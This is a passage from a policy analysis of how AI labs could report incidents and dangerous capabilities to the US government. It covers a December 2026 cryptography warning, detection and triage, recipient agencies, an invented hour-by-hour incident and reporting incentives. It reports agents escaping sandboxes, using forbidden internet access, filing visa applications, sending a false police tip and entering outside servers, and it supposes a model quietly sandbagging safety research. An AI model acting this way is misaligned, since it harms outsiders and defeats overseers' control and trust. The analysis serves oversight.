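The number of reports is uncertain, but *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* estimates that an office of 15 people would receive 100 to 1,000 a year, mostly from the five to ten companies that develop the most advanced models. Five companies that each tested five abilities every quarter would produce 100 reports a year. The estimate covers only dangerous capabilities, so reports of jailbreaks, attacks and misbehaving agents would add to the total. This is another reason to filter jailbreaks heavily.

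### The cryptography warning of December 2026

A capability warning from American AI companies became public on December 2, 2026, when US agencies said the companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, issued the statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director. After consulting the companies, the agencies concluded that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They linked the discoveries to frontier models' ability to solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve.

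Cryptography protects bank logins, private messages and software updates with mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. The widely used RSA method, for example, relies on how hard it is to find two large prime numbers from their product. A shortcut for solving the problem behind a method can weaken every product that uses that method. Replacing the method may take years because some products have it built into their hardware.

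The agencies did not name the companies, the affected methods or the date they learned of the discoveries. They apparently weren't referring to a result Anthropic had published two days earlier. In that work, unreleased Claude models found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Outside cryptographers cited in Sabin (2026), *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, said the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. Anthropic had shared its results with those cryptographers and the government before publishing.

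*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) treats the private discoveries as a separate matter, and *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports two details that support this. The NSA referred to more than one company, and its new guidance did not change the standards that Anthropic's models had attacked.

Several AI companies first told the government privately, and the government consulted them about the danger. At least one other technology company, Cloudflare, received a briefing, according to its chief executive, Matthew Prince. The public then got a general warning. It is unclear whether the AI companies used any channel that Michael had set up. They may have gone to contacts they already had.

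The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It also told them to find and remove several unapproved cryptographic methods, including some that commonly secure websites, and suggested larger versions of established methods as a stopgap. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the faster transition the same day. On December 3, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian standards, said it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring older methods.

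In this case, it makes sense to act before anyone can carry out an attack because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If labs had to report only actual harm, the government might not get a notice until someone had decrypted messages stolen years before. Requiring labs to report failed safeguards wouldn't help either, because the models hadn't malfunctioned.

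The public part of the warning went less well because it confused people. The NSA described the discoveries as a "significant threat" (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026), while the joint statement ruled out an immediate and widespread one. The two descriptions are compatible, since a danger can be serious and still years away. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

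Others tried to work out what the government had not disclosed. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack a common type of elliptic-curve cryptography without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had heard something similar from a source. Officials have confirmed neither account. Soghoian fears organizations will now rush their upgrades, which would cost more than a planned transition and could knock important systems offline.

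Officials had good reason to be vague, because naming a weak method shows attackers where to look. They could still have conveyed the urgency to the public better, for instance by saying whether an attack would take an intelligence agency months or whether a criminal could do it in an afternoon. A lab's private notice to the government would also need to include that information, as well as which systems are affected and how easily another model might make the same discovery.

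*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* described a similar hypothetical case in 2024. A company finds partway through training that a model has become very good at hacking critical infrastructure. The company tells a government coordinator, which alerts CISA. Agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses, and when an adversary builds a comparable model a year later, its attacks achieve little. But a year would not be enough to replace cryptography. An executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 to move their most important systems to new cryptography, and until 2035 to finish. A lab needs to report earlier when the repair will take longer, even if it is still unsure how serious its discovery is.

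### Models used only inside a lab

Six of the nine cases in the earlier table arose during training or testing, before any customer was involved. More have followed. In late September, according to Gioino, OpenAI disclosed another sandbox escape and paused training for the second time in three months. A system that covered only released products would miss most of the events that led the government to ask for warnings.

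The task force's leaders presumably meant their October demand to include internal use, since a test model's visa applications had prompted it. But the demand reportedly covered rogue behavior involving companies' "products", which might seem to exclude a research model that a lab never plans to sell. Michael's standards would have to explicitly cover internal use, both of research models and of products that staff run privately with the safeguards off. The Hugging Face attack involved one model of each kind.

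Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who directs a technology policy center at Georgetown University, called that attack a turning point and pointed out that the models were undergoing internal testing. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan thought switched-off safeguards might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but didn't link them to a particular one.

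Existing work on AI incidents offers limited help. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, for example, discusses monitoring only for systems already in use outside the lab. That is a reasonable starting point when most of the people a model could harm are its users, but it works poorly for agents that can reach a government website during training.

Including internal models creates a problem, because labs run many tests meant to provoke bad behavior. If staff ask a model to try to deceive them and it succeeds, the test has worked, and California's reporting law exempts this kind of deception. A practical rule would require a report when the behavior went beyond what the test allowed. A lab would not have to report a model that broke into its practice target, but OpenAI would have had to report its agents in June, when they were using internet access that the test had forbidden.

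A lab may have to report dangerous capabilities, though, even if it finds them in a test that stays within its limits. A lab can learn what a model can do months before releasing it, and may never release it. If the duty to warn began only at release, officials would get no head start over attackers who could buy access the same day.

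## How would a warning get from a lab to the government?

Officials have not described the route a warning would take, and Michael is still building the system. At the task force's November meeting, he discussed work with AI companies on standard protocols for reporting incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent sells software tools and is a weak source for White House news, and its article dates the meeting to both a Thursday and November 14, a Saturday. But its account fits press reports of Michael's update on Thursday, November 12. By early December there was apparently no public draft, reporting form or deadline, and officials had not named the office that would receive the warnings.

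Wasinger and Yang (2026) write in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* that the task force's 120-day review reportedly covers how labs report incidents and how Washington should respond. The review's recommendations, due around February 12, could therefore include reporting rules, although Michael may have a working system before then.

The nearest thing to a published procedure came out on October 16, the day after Michael received the assignment. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate AI agents. NIST's contribution came from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests frontier models. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building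 Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the guidance also creates channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on AI test environments.

The guidance concentrates on agents that break their operator's limits without being told to. It mostly doesn't cover stolen model weights or jailbreaks, so Michael's system has to be broader. "Notify Government" is ninth of the ten practices, after those for stopping the agents and strengthening their containment. The agencies want labs to consult all ten throughout an incident. A lab that followed them in order instead would notify the government too late for an early warning.

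A complete system needs seven steps: detection, triage inside the lab, a first notice, a fuller report, assessment by the government, a warning to those at risk, and closure. Michael has not publicly chosen among the options for any of these steps.

### Detection

Anthropic's model sent the false homicide tip in Philadelphia in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police department in early October. Hoefer writes that police criticized a delay of roughly two months. As in Australia, most of the delay came before the lab knew what its model had done, so a prompt warning depends heavily on detection.

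Automated monitors can find some behavior sooner, such as breaking into a company, which produces network traffic and suspicious commands. Other problems are harder for them to recognize. If a model quietly put less effort into safety research than into its other work, each poor result could look like an ordinary failure, and the difference might be visible only across many tasks. An engineer looking at one poor result would have little reason to raise an alarm, and it would be unclear when a reporting deadline began. A lab with good monitors for hacking could therefore still miss a problem that officials would want to know about.

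Regular disclosure works better than incident reports for gradual changes, such as AI taking over more of a lab's research, because nobody has to decide that an incident happened on a particular day. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a form of such disclosure that would require firms to report how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

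Labs can find out about sudden events in three main ways: through monitors, reviews of old records, and outsiders. Monitors are fast but catch mainly what their designers expected. Reviews of old records found several of this year's break-ins, but only months after they happened. Outsiders may notice first, as Hugging Face did, but only if the agents do something conspicuous. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that labs test and secure their monitors, set up channels for reports from affected outsiders, and work with independent auditors.

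Reviewing the records on a schedule would help. Anthropic took at least 16 weeks to notice the first visa application. A monthly review that caught it would have cut that to about four weeks at most, even with the same monitors. Reviewing every run would be expensive, but a lab could begin with runs where an agent had internet access.

### Triage and the first notice

Once a monitor raises an alert, someone at the lab has to judge how serious it is. An on-call engineer can do this in minutes but may lack context, as in June, when OpenAI's staff let a suspicious hacking test continue. A committee of managers and lawyers would know more but might take a day to assemble on a weekend. Labs can reduce this trade-off by agreeing on criteria beforehand, so the engineer only has to check whether an event meets them. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that each lab establish a severity score. They also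 list severity scores as an area for future work, so labs don't yet have a common scale and could rate the same event differently.

Labs also have to protect the evidence during triage. The guidance recommends running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, which gives an agent fewer places to hide something for later. But deleting that infrastructure after a test may also delete the best record of what the agent did, so labs need to keep logs somewhere else, where the agent can't alter them. If the agent is inside someone else's network, stopping it should still come before preserving evidence.

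The next choice is between a short notice sent quickly and a complete one sent later. OpenAI chose completeness in Australia, and the government waited about 26 days after the company discovered the breaches. A complete account is easier to act on and less likely to need correcting. But officials need very little information to begin protecting people:

- what happened, and whether it is still going on
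- which outside systems or people it may affect
- what the lab has done to stop it
- how confident the lab is in this account
- whom to call for more, at any hour

An engineer could write that in half an hour. Some early notices will be wrong, and officials may disturb a hospital's security team over nothing. This seems acceptable for serious events, provided that a lab can mark its notice as preliminary and correct it freely. Labs will be less willing to guess if they fear that officials or plaintiffs will use a wrong guess against them, so the design has to address liability.

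A lab may have reasons to delay a warning. The Department of Homeland Security, in recommendations to federal agencies on cyber incident reports, described situations in which an immediate report might do harm. SecurityWeek's *Incident Response* lists risks to critical infrastructure, national security, public safety and ongoing police investigations. These are good reasons to delay a public announcement, but weaker reasons to delay a confidential call to a single government office, which is all a first notice requires.

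OpenAI's single email to a generic Australian inbox was easy to overlook. The Pentagon's channel for defense companies is more secure because a company needs an approved digital certificate to submit a report, according to *Report a Cyber Incident*, a page from the Pentagon's cyber crime center (DC3). But a lab has to get the certificate before anything goes wrong. It also needs a phone line or device that doesn't depend on its own network, because intruders already inside that network may be able to read its messages.

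Officials and lab staff will probably handle a warning better if they already know each other. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), a review of a national exercise in responding to a major cyberattack, found that established relationships are key to coordinating effectively. Participants valued information-sharing networks that were familiar and timely. Officials and labs could build such relationships through joint drills, the first of which could be as simple as an unannounced test call at night.

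### The choice of recipient

The government could name one office to receive all notices or let labs report to several. Reporting to several would let specialists hear sooner, and a failure in one office wouldn't stop the warning. But a lab in the middle of an incident would have to work out whether to contact an intelligence agency, the military or a standards body, and each agency might assume that another was acting. A single office avoids both problems, as long as it is staffed around the clock and automatically sends copies of each notice to the other agencies. The Department of Homeland Security recommended a similar arrangement for ordinary cyber incidents, with a single reporting portal and a model form.

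Five bodies are plausible recipients. The comparison below rests partly on judgment, particularly in the last two columns.

| Recipient | Expertise | Secrecy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Military networks; already takes cyber reports from defense companies | High | Low to moderate: Michael works there, and the military buys AI from some labs |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Foreign threats and combining warnings; less hands-on technical work | High | Low: Clayton heads it and chairs the task force |
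| NSA | Codes, foreign hackers and AI security | Very high | Moderate: part of the Pentagon, with its own interest in using software flaws |
| CAISSI | Testing frontier models | Moderate | In doubt, because of its ties to the White House |
| CISA | Cyber incidents and infrastructure | Moderate | Moderate: a civilian agency that doesn't test models or spy |

The Pentagon is an obvious candidate because Michael works there. It also has experience helping companies and collecting their reports. DC3's *DIB Support and Resources* describes a voluntary program in which researchers look for weaknesses in defense companies' public systems and check what they find. But not all labs consider themselves defense companies, and a civilian victim, such as a school or a foreign health service, might be uneasy about learning of a break-in from the US military.

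ODNI could compare a lab's notice with secret intelligence. If a lab suspected that a foreign government had stolen its weights, other agencies might already have evidence of the theft. But ODNI coordinates other agencies and would have to hand the technical investigation to one of them.

The NSA has the strongest technical case. It can keep secrets, it co-wrote the October guidance through a center that specializes in AI security, and it already tests models before release alongside CAISSI, according to Emergent. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so if a lab reported that its model had found a flaw in widely used software, some officials might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it. A rule that lets another agency insist on repairing the flaw would reduce that temptation.

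CISA is better placed to help victims, because its job is to protect civilian networks. According to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, federal civilian agencies must notify it about incidents affecting their own systems, while reports from everyone else are voluntary. If an AI agent broke into one of these agencies, CISA would receive both the lab's notice and the agency's. CISA has less experience with how models behave, and little reason to know about pathogens.

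CISA looks like the best office to take the first call about agents and break-ins, with the NSA and CAISSI receiving copies at once. The first call about stolen weights or discoveries in cryptography should probably go to the NSA, because even the existence of a report may be sensitive. Michael could still give labs one phone number for everything and have the person who answers choose between CISA and the NSA. He may choose something else, and Pentagon officials may well prefer a system that they run themselves.

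### CAISSI's independence

CAISSI knows the most about frontier models, but it is small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

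Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about CAISSI. An earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), supports their account. Relaying a story from The Information, it said the administration planned in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and to Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center.

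Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others argue that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and the center could then run better tests but have less freedom to report unwelcome results.

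Independence matters more for judging a warning than for receiving one. A White House office could pass on an urgent call as quickly as anyone, and might get a faster response from other agencies. But someone then has to decide whether the lab's failure was serious and whether to tell others, and an administration that wants American companies to stay ahead of China has a reason to rate the failure as less serious. A notice would be harder to suppress if it went automatically to two agencies that answer to different people, especially if both had to record their assessments.

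### The fuller report and the government's assessment

The fuller report explains what happened, why, and what the lab has changed. Hoefer notes that the October guidance calls for much of this, including preserved evidence, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. A lab could send everything when its investigation ends, but sending updates at fixed times is safer because an investigation can always run longer.

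A standard form makes reports easier to compare. In November, CISA revised its form for ordinary cyber incidents to remove duplicate questions, improve accuracy and help analysts decide which reports to handle first, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). Spotting links between incidents would be especially useful for AI, because labs use the same contractors and similar test setups. If two labs named the same evaluation partner on their forms, an analyst could easily link the reports.

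The usual cyber incident form won't be enough. In an ordinary incident, a computer system is the target. NIST, NSA and CISA point out that in a control incident the AI system is the source, and there may be no damaged computer. For example, an agent might move money without permission or operate machinery. The form would need questions about the agent's instructions, the tools and internet access it had, which safeguards were off, and whether copies of the same model are running elsewhere.

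Officials then have to assess the report, and they may not have enough capable staff to do it. GovCIO Media's *Cyber Incident Reporting Key to Robust Federal Security Strategies* reported that Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told a congressional hearing that CISA was "deluged with information that's not helpful to them". Her industry would have to follow the reporting law Congress was then drafting, so she had an interest in keeping it narrow. She also suggested a regular feedback loop between the agency and the companies, which would cost little. If officials told labs which reports had been useful, the labs could learn what to leave out.

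The assessment should not rest only on the lab's own account. OpenAI, for example, limited the outside analysis of the Hugging Face attack to a single week. Government analysts could ask for the original logs and, in serious cases, for access to the model to try to reproduce the behavior. These requests would be intrusive, and logs may contain trade secrets or customers' data, so it makes sense to reserve them for events where the estimate of how many other people are at risk depends on the lab's explanation.

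### Warning the people at risk

The October guidance gives labs the job of coordinating with affected parties. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly justified because the guidance is voluntary and written mainly for the organizations that run the agents. If an agent enters a company's server, the company has no assurance that anyone will tell it.

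A lab can usually warn a victim fastest because it has the logs. But it may not know who owns a server, and a small utility might think a call from an unfamiliar AI company is a scam. A government official is easier to verify and may already know someone at the utility. No victim would be warned if the lab and the government each waited for the other, so the sensible rule is for the lab to call any victim it can identify and for the government to confirm the warning and find the other victims.

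Other labs need to know that a particular contractor left internet access on, or that agents are exploiting a flaw in a common piece of software. They don't need to know who the victim was, so officials can remove the victim's name and send the technical details the same day. If several labs are about to run the same test, this warning may do more good than the one to the victim.

The broadest option is public guidance. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in December CISA advised government agencies and critical infrastructure operators on defending against intrusions by AI agents, including through faster containment. This kind of advice reaches organizations that no lab would think to call, but they can't learn from it whether an agent is in their network now.

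### Closing a case

A case needs a clear end, or officials will lose track of which problems still exist. The simplest way to close one is for the lab to declare that it has repaired the fault, but officials should not rely on that alone. In July, OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet a day after the company resumed hacking tests. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that labs verify and strengthen containment before restarting their agents.

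The government could instead require its own approval before a test resumes. This would catch some bad repairs, but it would also amount to a licensing rule, which Michael's side of the administration opposes. It might discourage reporting too, since a lab that kept quiet could go on working. As a compromise, the lab could decide when to restart but send the government evidence that the repair works. Officials would close the case after reading the evidence and reopen it if the same fault returned.

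Closure is also the time to work out who should have done what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. This division is still difficult in cases like Google's, where Google built the model and Irregular ran the test. A rule that didn't say which of them had to report might have left each expecting the other to do it.

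### The Council on Foreign Relations proposal

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, has proposed that the government and the industry write the notification rules together. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, published on October 7, Nguyen expects the six companies that signed the accord to form a self-regulatory organization, which would set rules for its own members. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which Clayton oversaw as chairman of the SEC, does this on Wall Street. Nguyen suggests that the task force and the new organization agree on procedures for major national security or cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and cites OpenAI's break-ins as examples.

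The main advantage of having a joint body write the rules is practical knowledge. Lab engineers know what they can establish in the first hour of an incident and which logs they keep, and officials know what they need to warn a power company. Either group alone would probably require the wrong things. A joint body could also revise the rules within weeks after a new kind of incident, much faster than an agency can normally change a regulation.

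The obvious objection is that companies would help define their own duties. Nguyen himself writes that nobody will trust the six companies if they alone define what safety means and who judges it. He would add other members, including banks and health companies that use frontier models, government AI labs and public-interest groups. If the organization rejected their advice, these members could say so publicly or complain to an overseer chosen by the task force. Nguyen designed these protections for safety standards in general, but they would suit notification rules too. Hospitals and banks, as likely victims, would push for earlier warnings than a lab might volunteer.

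Another weakness is that the six founding companies would not include smaller developers or evaluation contractors such as Irregular. The labs' agreements would need to require contractors to follow the procedures.

Nguyen wrote a week before Michael received the assignment. Michael is reportedly working with companies on standard protocols, so the government and companies are both taking part, as Nguyen proposed, but there is no sign that the work involves a self-regulatory organization.

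### An invented incident, hour by hour

In the following example, the lab, the water company and all the times are invented. The procedure is one possible design, in which CISA takes the first call.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | During a training run on a Saturday, an agent that is looking for data on water prices guesses a password and enters a water company's billing server. |
| Hour 3 | The agent saves its notes, including the password, on a public website. No monitor reacts. |
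| Hour 6 | A monitor flags traffic to an address that is not on the lab's approved list. |
| Hour 7 | The on-call engineer stops the run and copies the logs before the system deletes the test machine. |
| Hour 8 | The event meets the lab's written criteria because the agent entered an outside system. The engineer phones CISA and sends a five-line notice, marked preliminary. She doesn't yet know who owns the server or that the password is public. |
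| Hour 9 | CISA's duty officer sends copies to the NSA and CAISSI and traces the server to the water company. |
| Hour 10 | The officer calls the company's emergency contact. The company disconnects the server, changes the password and confirms that its pumps run on a separate network. |
| Hour 13 | The lab finds the public notes in its logs. It asks the website to remove them and tells CISA. |
| Hour 24 | The lab sends an update. It withdraws an earlier suspicion that the agent had copied customers' bank details. |
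| Hour 30 | CISA warns other labs, without naming anyone, that a common setting lets agents reach unapproved addresses. One of them finds the same setting in a test planned for Monday. |
| Hour 72 | The lab sends its fuller report, with the logs and the cause. |
| Day 12 | The lab shows that its repair has held up under testing, and CISA closes the case. |

In this example, a stranger could have used the password for seven hours, from hour 3 to hour 10. If the lab had waited to send a complete report at hour 72, and CISA had again needed two hours to reach the company, a stranger could have used the password for 71 hours. The engineer didn't know about the password when she called, so she couldn't have given it as a reason for urgency. If the monitor had missed the traffic and the lab had found the break-in during a monthly review, the company could have been exposed for weeks, however quickly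 the engineer then called.

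## What would a lab gain or risk by reporting?

A lab that reports a problem can get government help and protect the people at risk sooner. But it also gives officials, and perhaps plaintiffs, evidence of its mistakes. For now, the choice to report is mostly the lab's. Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) at the end of November that companies decide how, when and what to report after a model breaks out of its limits.

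The task force has tried to influence that choice. In October it threatened labs that stayed silent, and in mid-November it began pressing federal agencies to go easier on companies that come forward.

### The threat of export controls

The October warning to AI companies named no penalty, but Michael suggested one a week later. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate With* reported that in an interview he vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate with the government. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, adds that a White House official had already named export controls as a possible penalty. Michael agreed that they were appropriate and named Justice Department enforcement as another tool.

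Export controls restrict who may receive a technology from the United States. They can also cover foreigners inside the country, so controls on a model may affect a lab's own staff.

The government had used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. According to Techdirt, the trigger was a jailbreak of a newly released model, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had tipped off the government. Michael said Anthropic refused to pull the model back and was under export controls within two hours. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman quotes the order as barring "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States" from using Anthropic's most powerful models. Americans could in theory have kept using them, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reported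 that the two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. That is about 5 percent of a year's sales of the models, not counting sales lost if customers left for a competitor.

The June case makes the threat credible, but it is a poor example of a lab being punished for silence. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) cites a senior official who blamed the controls on Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns. Michael's account is similar. Both officials were defending their own administration's decision, but if they are right, an early report might not have prevented the controls. A lab could conclude that quietly fixing a jailbreak is safer than telling officials, who might demand that it withdraw the model.

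The cryptography discoveries may also have taught labs that disclosing a result can put their research at risk. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, mentions that the NSA reportedly asked major AI companies to pause their research on breaking cryptography. There may be good security reasons for such a request, but a company that expects to lose a line of research by disclosing a result has a reason to delay.

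Export controls are also too severe for most reporting failures. The labs know that the government is unlikely to take a leading American model off the market because a lab reported a guessed password two weeks late. Smaller, predictable penalties would be more believable, but Michael would need an agency with the legal authority to impose them.

### The November advice and the December memo

The task force changed its approach at its meeting on November 12. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) gives the fullest account of the advice, summarizing a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The task force wanted agencies to give companies "regulatory flexibility" for at least 12 months if they voluntarily reported security weaknesses and incidents in good faith. It argued that existing security standards may be out of date now that AI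 has made attackers more capable. It also wanted clearer reporting requirements with less duplication.

Emergent adds that officials thought the old standards for taking action against companies discouraged them from sharing information. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), which relays Reuters, describes only a discussion of possible approaches and says the task force adopted no rule or legal protection.

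The advice may not cover AI labs. Emergent presents it as an offer to AI companies, but Newsroom America describes help for companies "affected by AI-driven cyberattacks" and for operators of critical infrastructure. In Constantin's account of the same meeting, Michael's reporting standards for AI developers and the legal worries of banks and energy firms were separate topics. The advice was therefore probably meant mainly for victims of attacks. A lab would qualify if someone used AI to steal its model weights. If the lab's own agent broke into a hospital's server, the hospital would be the affected company. The visa applications might not count as a cybersecurity incident.

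A White House memo dated December 7 took the idea further. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, reports that it directs agencies to spend the next 12 months encouraging companies to share information, including about incidents they have no legal duty to disclose. Agencies are also to review their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that a report can create. Companies remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report. In a statement carried by The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026), Clayton addressed the memo to operators of critical infrastructure "and other sectors", which could include AI labs, although the statement doesn't name them.

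In the November document, the 12 months were a period of leniency, but in the December one they are apparently the time agencies have to work out what leniency to offer, since 정 writes that each agency must prepare its measures within that period. A lab that reports next week may therefore have only a sign of goodwill to rely on. The emphasis on voluntary reports is also a problem, because a report that state or European law requires may not count as voluntary.

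The October threats were aimed at companies that hide problems, and the leniency advised in November was for companies that report them, so a government can sensibly use both. Emergent overstates the change when it calls the November advice a reversal. The threats and the leniency conflict mainly when a lab discovers an old incident. The October warning condemned "delayed notification", so a lab that learns in July of a break-in from April may fear punishment for the three months it has already lost, and staying quiet would lengthen the delay. A reporting deadline should therefore start when the lab discovers the problem.

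### What an agency can promise

Federal agencies can largely decide which violations to pursue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. An agency that adopts the task force's advice can waive its own fines, but other people and institutions can still take action.

| Source of legal risk | Would one agency's leniency remove it? |
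|---|---|
| Fines and orders from that agency | Yes, while the policy lasts |
| Action by another federal agency | Only if that agency makes the same promise |
| Lawsuits by victims, customers or shareholders | No |
| Enforcement by a state or a foreign government | No |
| Criminal charges | Only if the Justice Department agrees |

Lawsuits may worry a lab most. If a lab's agent damaged a company's servers, the company could sue the lab for negligence. Unless a law protected the lab's report, the company's lawyers could ask a court to make the lab hand it over, then use it to help prove their case. The task force can't prevent this by advising agencies.

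Criminal charges are less likely, since most hacking offenses require intent and nobody told the agents in this year's cases to attack real companies. But a civil regulator can't promise that prosecutors won't bring them. On December 3, the Justice Department issued its own guidance on how prosecutors should assess compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. According to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026), officials highlighted controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing. Lying to federal officials is also a crime, though an honest mistake in a preliminary notice is not.

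Even the promise about fines may not last. The federal government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. If an agency offered 12 months of leniency and then changed its mind, it could still have about four years to pursue an incident from that period. A company that had relied on a written promise would have a good argument against the penalty, but would have to make it in court.

Congress could give stronger protection, because a federal statute can block lawsuits and override state law. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft, covering only the Defense Department, that would combine AI incident reporting with protected disclosure.

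### Working out the incentive

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how threats and leniency could change a lab's decision. Suppose a lab that reports an incident loses 20 through damage to its reputation and 30 through penalties, for a total of 50. If it stays silent, there is a 40 percent chance that someone finds out, in which case it loses 120. The expected loss from silence is therefore 48, so a lab that considered only these losses would stay silent.

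| Policy | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 + 30 = 50 | 40% × 120 = 48 | Silence |
| No penalty for reporting | 20 | 40% × 120 = 48 | Reporting |
| Higher cost if silence is discovered | 20 + 30 = 50 | 40% × 140 = 56 | Reporting |
| Both changes | 20 | 40% × 140 = 56 | Reporting |

The lab would report if the penalty fell below 28 or if the loss from discovered silence rose above 125. Either change is enough because the starting losses are so close.

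In practice, much depends on the chance of discovery. The public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the labs themselves, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The list doesn't show how many incidents remain undiscovered, but it does suggest that the chance of discovery varies widely. Agents that take over dozens of a technology company's servers will probably attract attention. If the chance of discovery is 90 percent, the expected loss from silence is 108, and the lab should report even if it faces the full penalty.

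An agent that fills in a few government forms may go unnoticed. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the lab's expected loss from staying silent is only 12. Even if every agency waived its penalties, reporting would still mean a loss of 20 in reputation, so the lab would stay silent unless the loss from discovered silence exceeded 200. Leniency is therefore least effective for inconspicuous incidents, which officials are least likely to learn about in any other way.

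Yet Anthropic reported its visa applications itself, so labs evidently care about things the calculation leaves out. A company may want to do the right thing, value a reputation for candor, or worry that an employee will talk. It may also want officials' trust the next time they consider restricting one of its models.

A lab may also stay silent because agencies can't waive penalties from private lawsuits. Suppose the chance of discovery is 25 percent, so silence costs 30, and half of the 30 in penalties for a lab that reports comes from regulators and half from private lawsuits. If regulators waive their half, reporting still costs 35. That is more than silence costs, so the lab stays silent even though the agencies have waived all they can.

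Officials could instead raise the chance of discovery by having outside auditors inspect test records or by giving employees a confidential way to report problems. If that raised the chance from 40 to 60 percent in the original example, the lab's expected loss from staying silent would be 72, and it would report even without leniency. This may be the better approach for incidents that are hard to notice.

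### Aviation's reporting system

The best-known precedent for protected reporting began with a crash on December 1, 1974, when a Trans World Airlines jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. AI labs had much the same problem this year when several used the same evaluation contractor.

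The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

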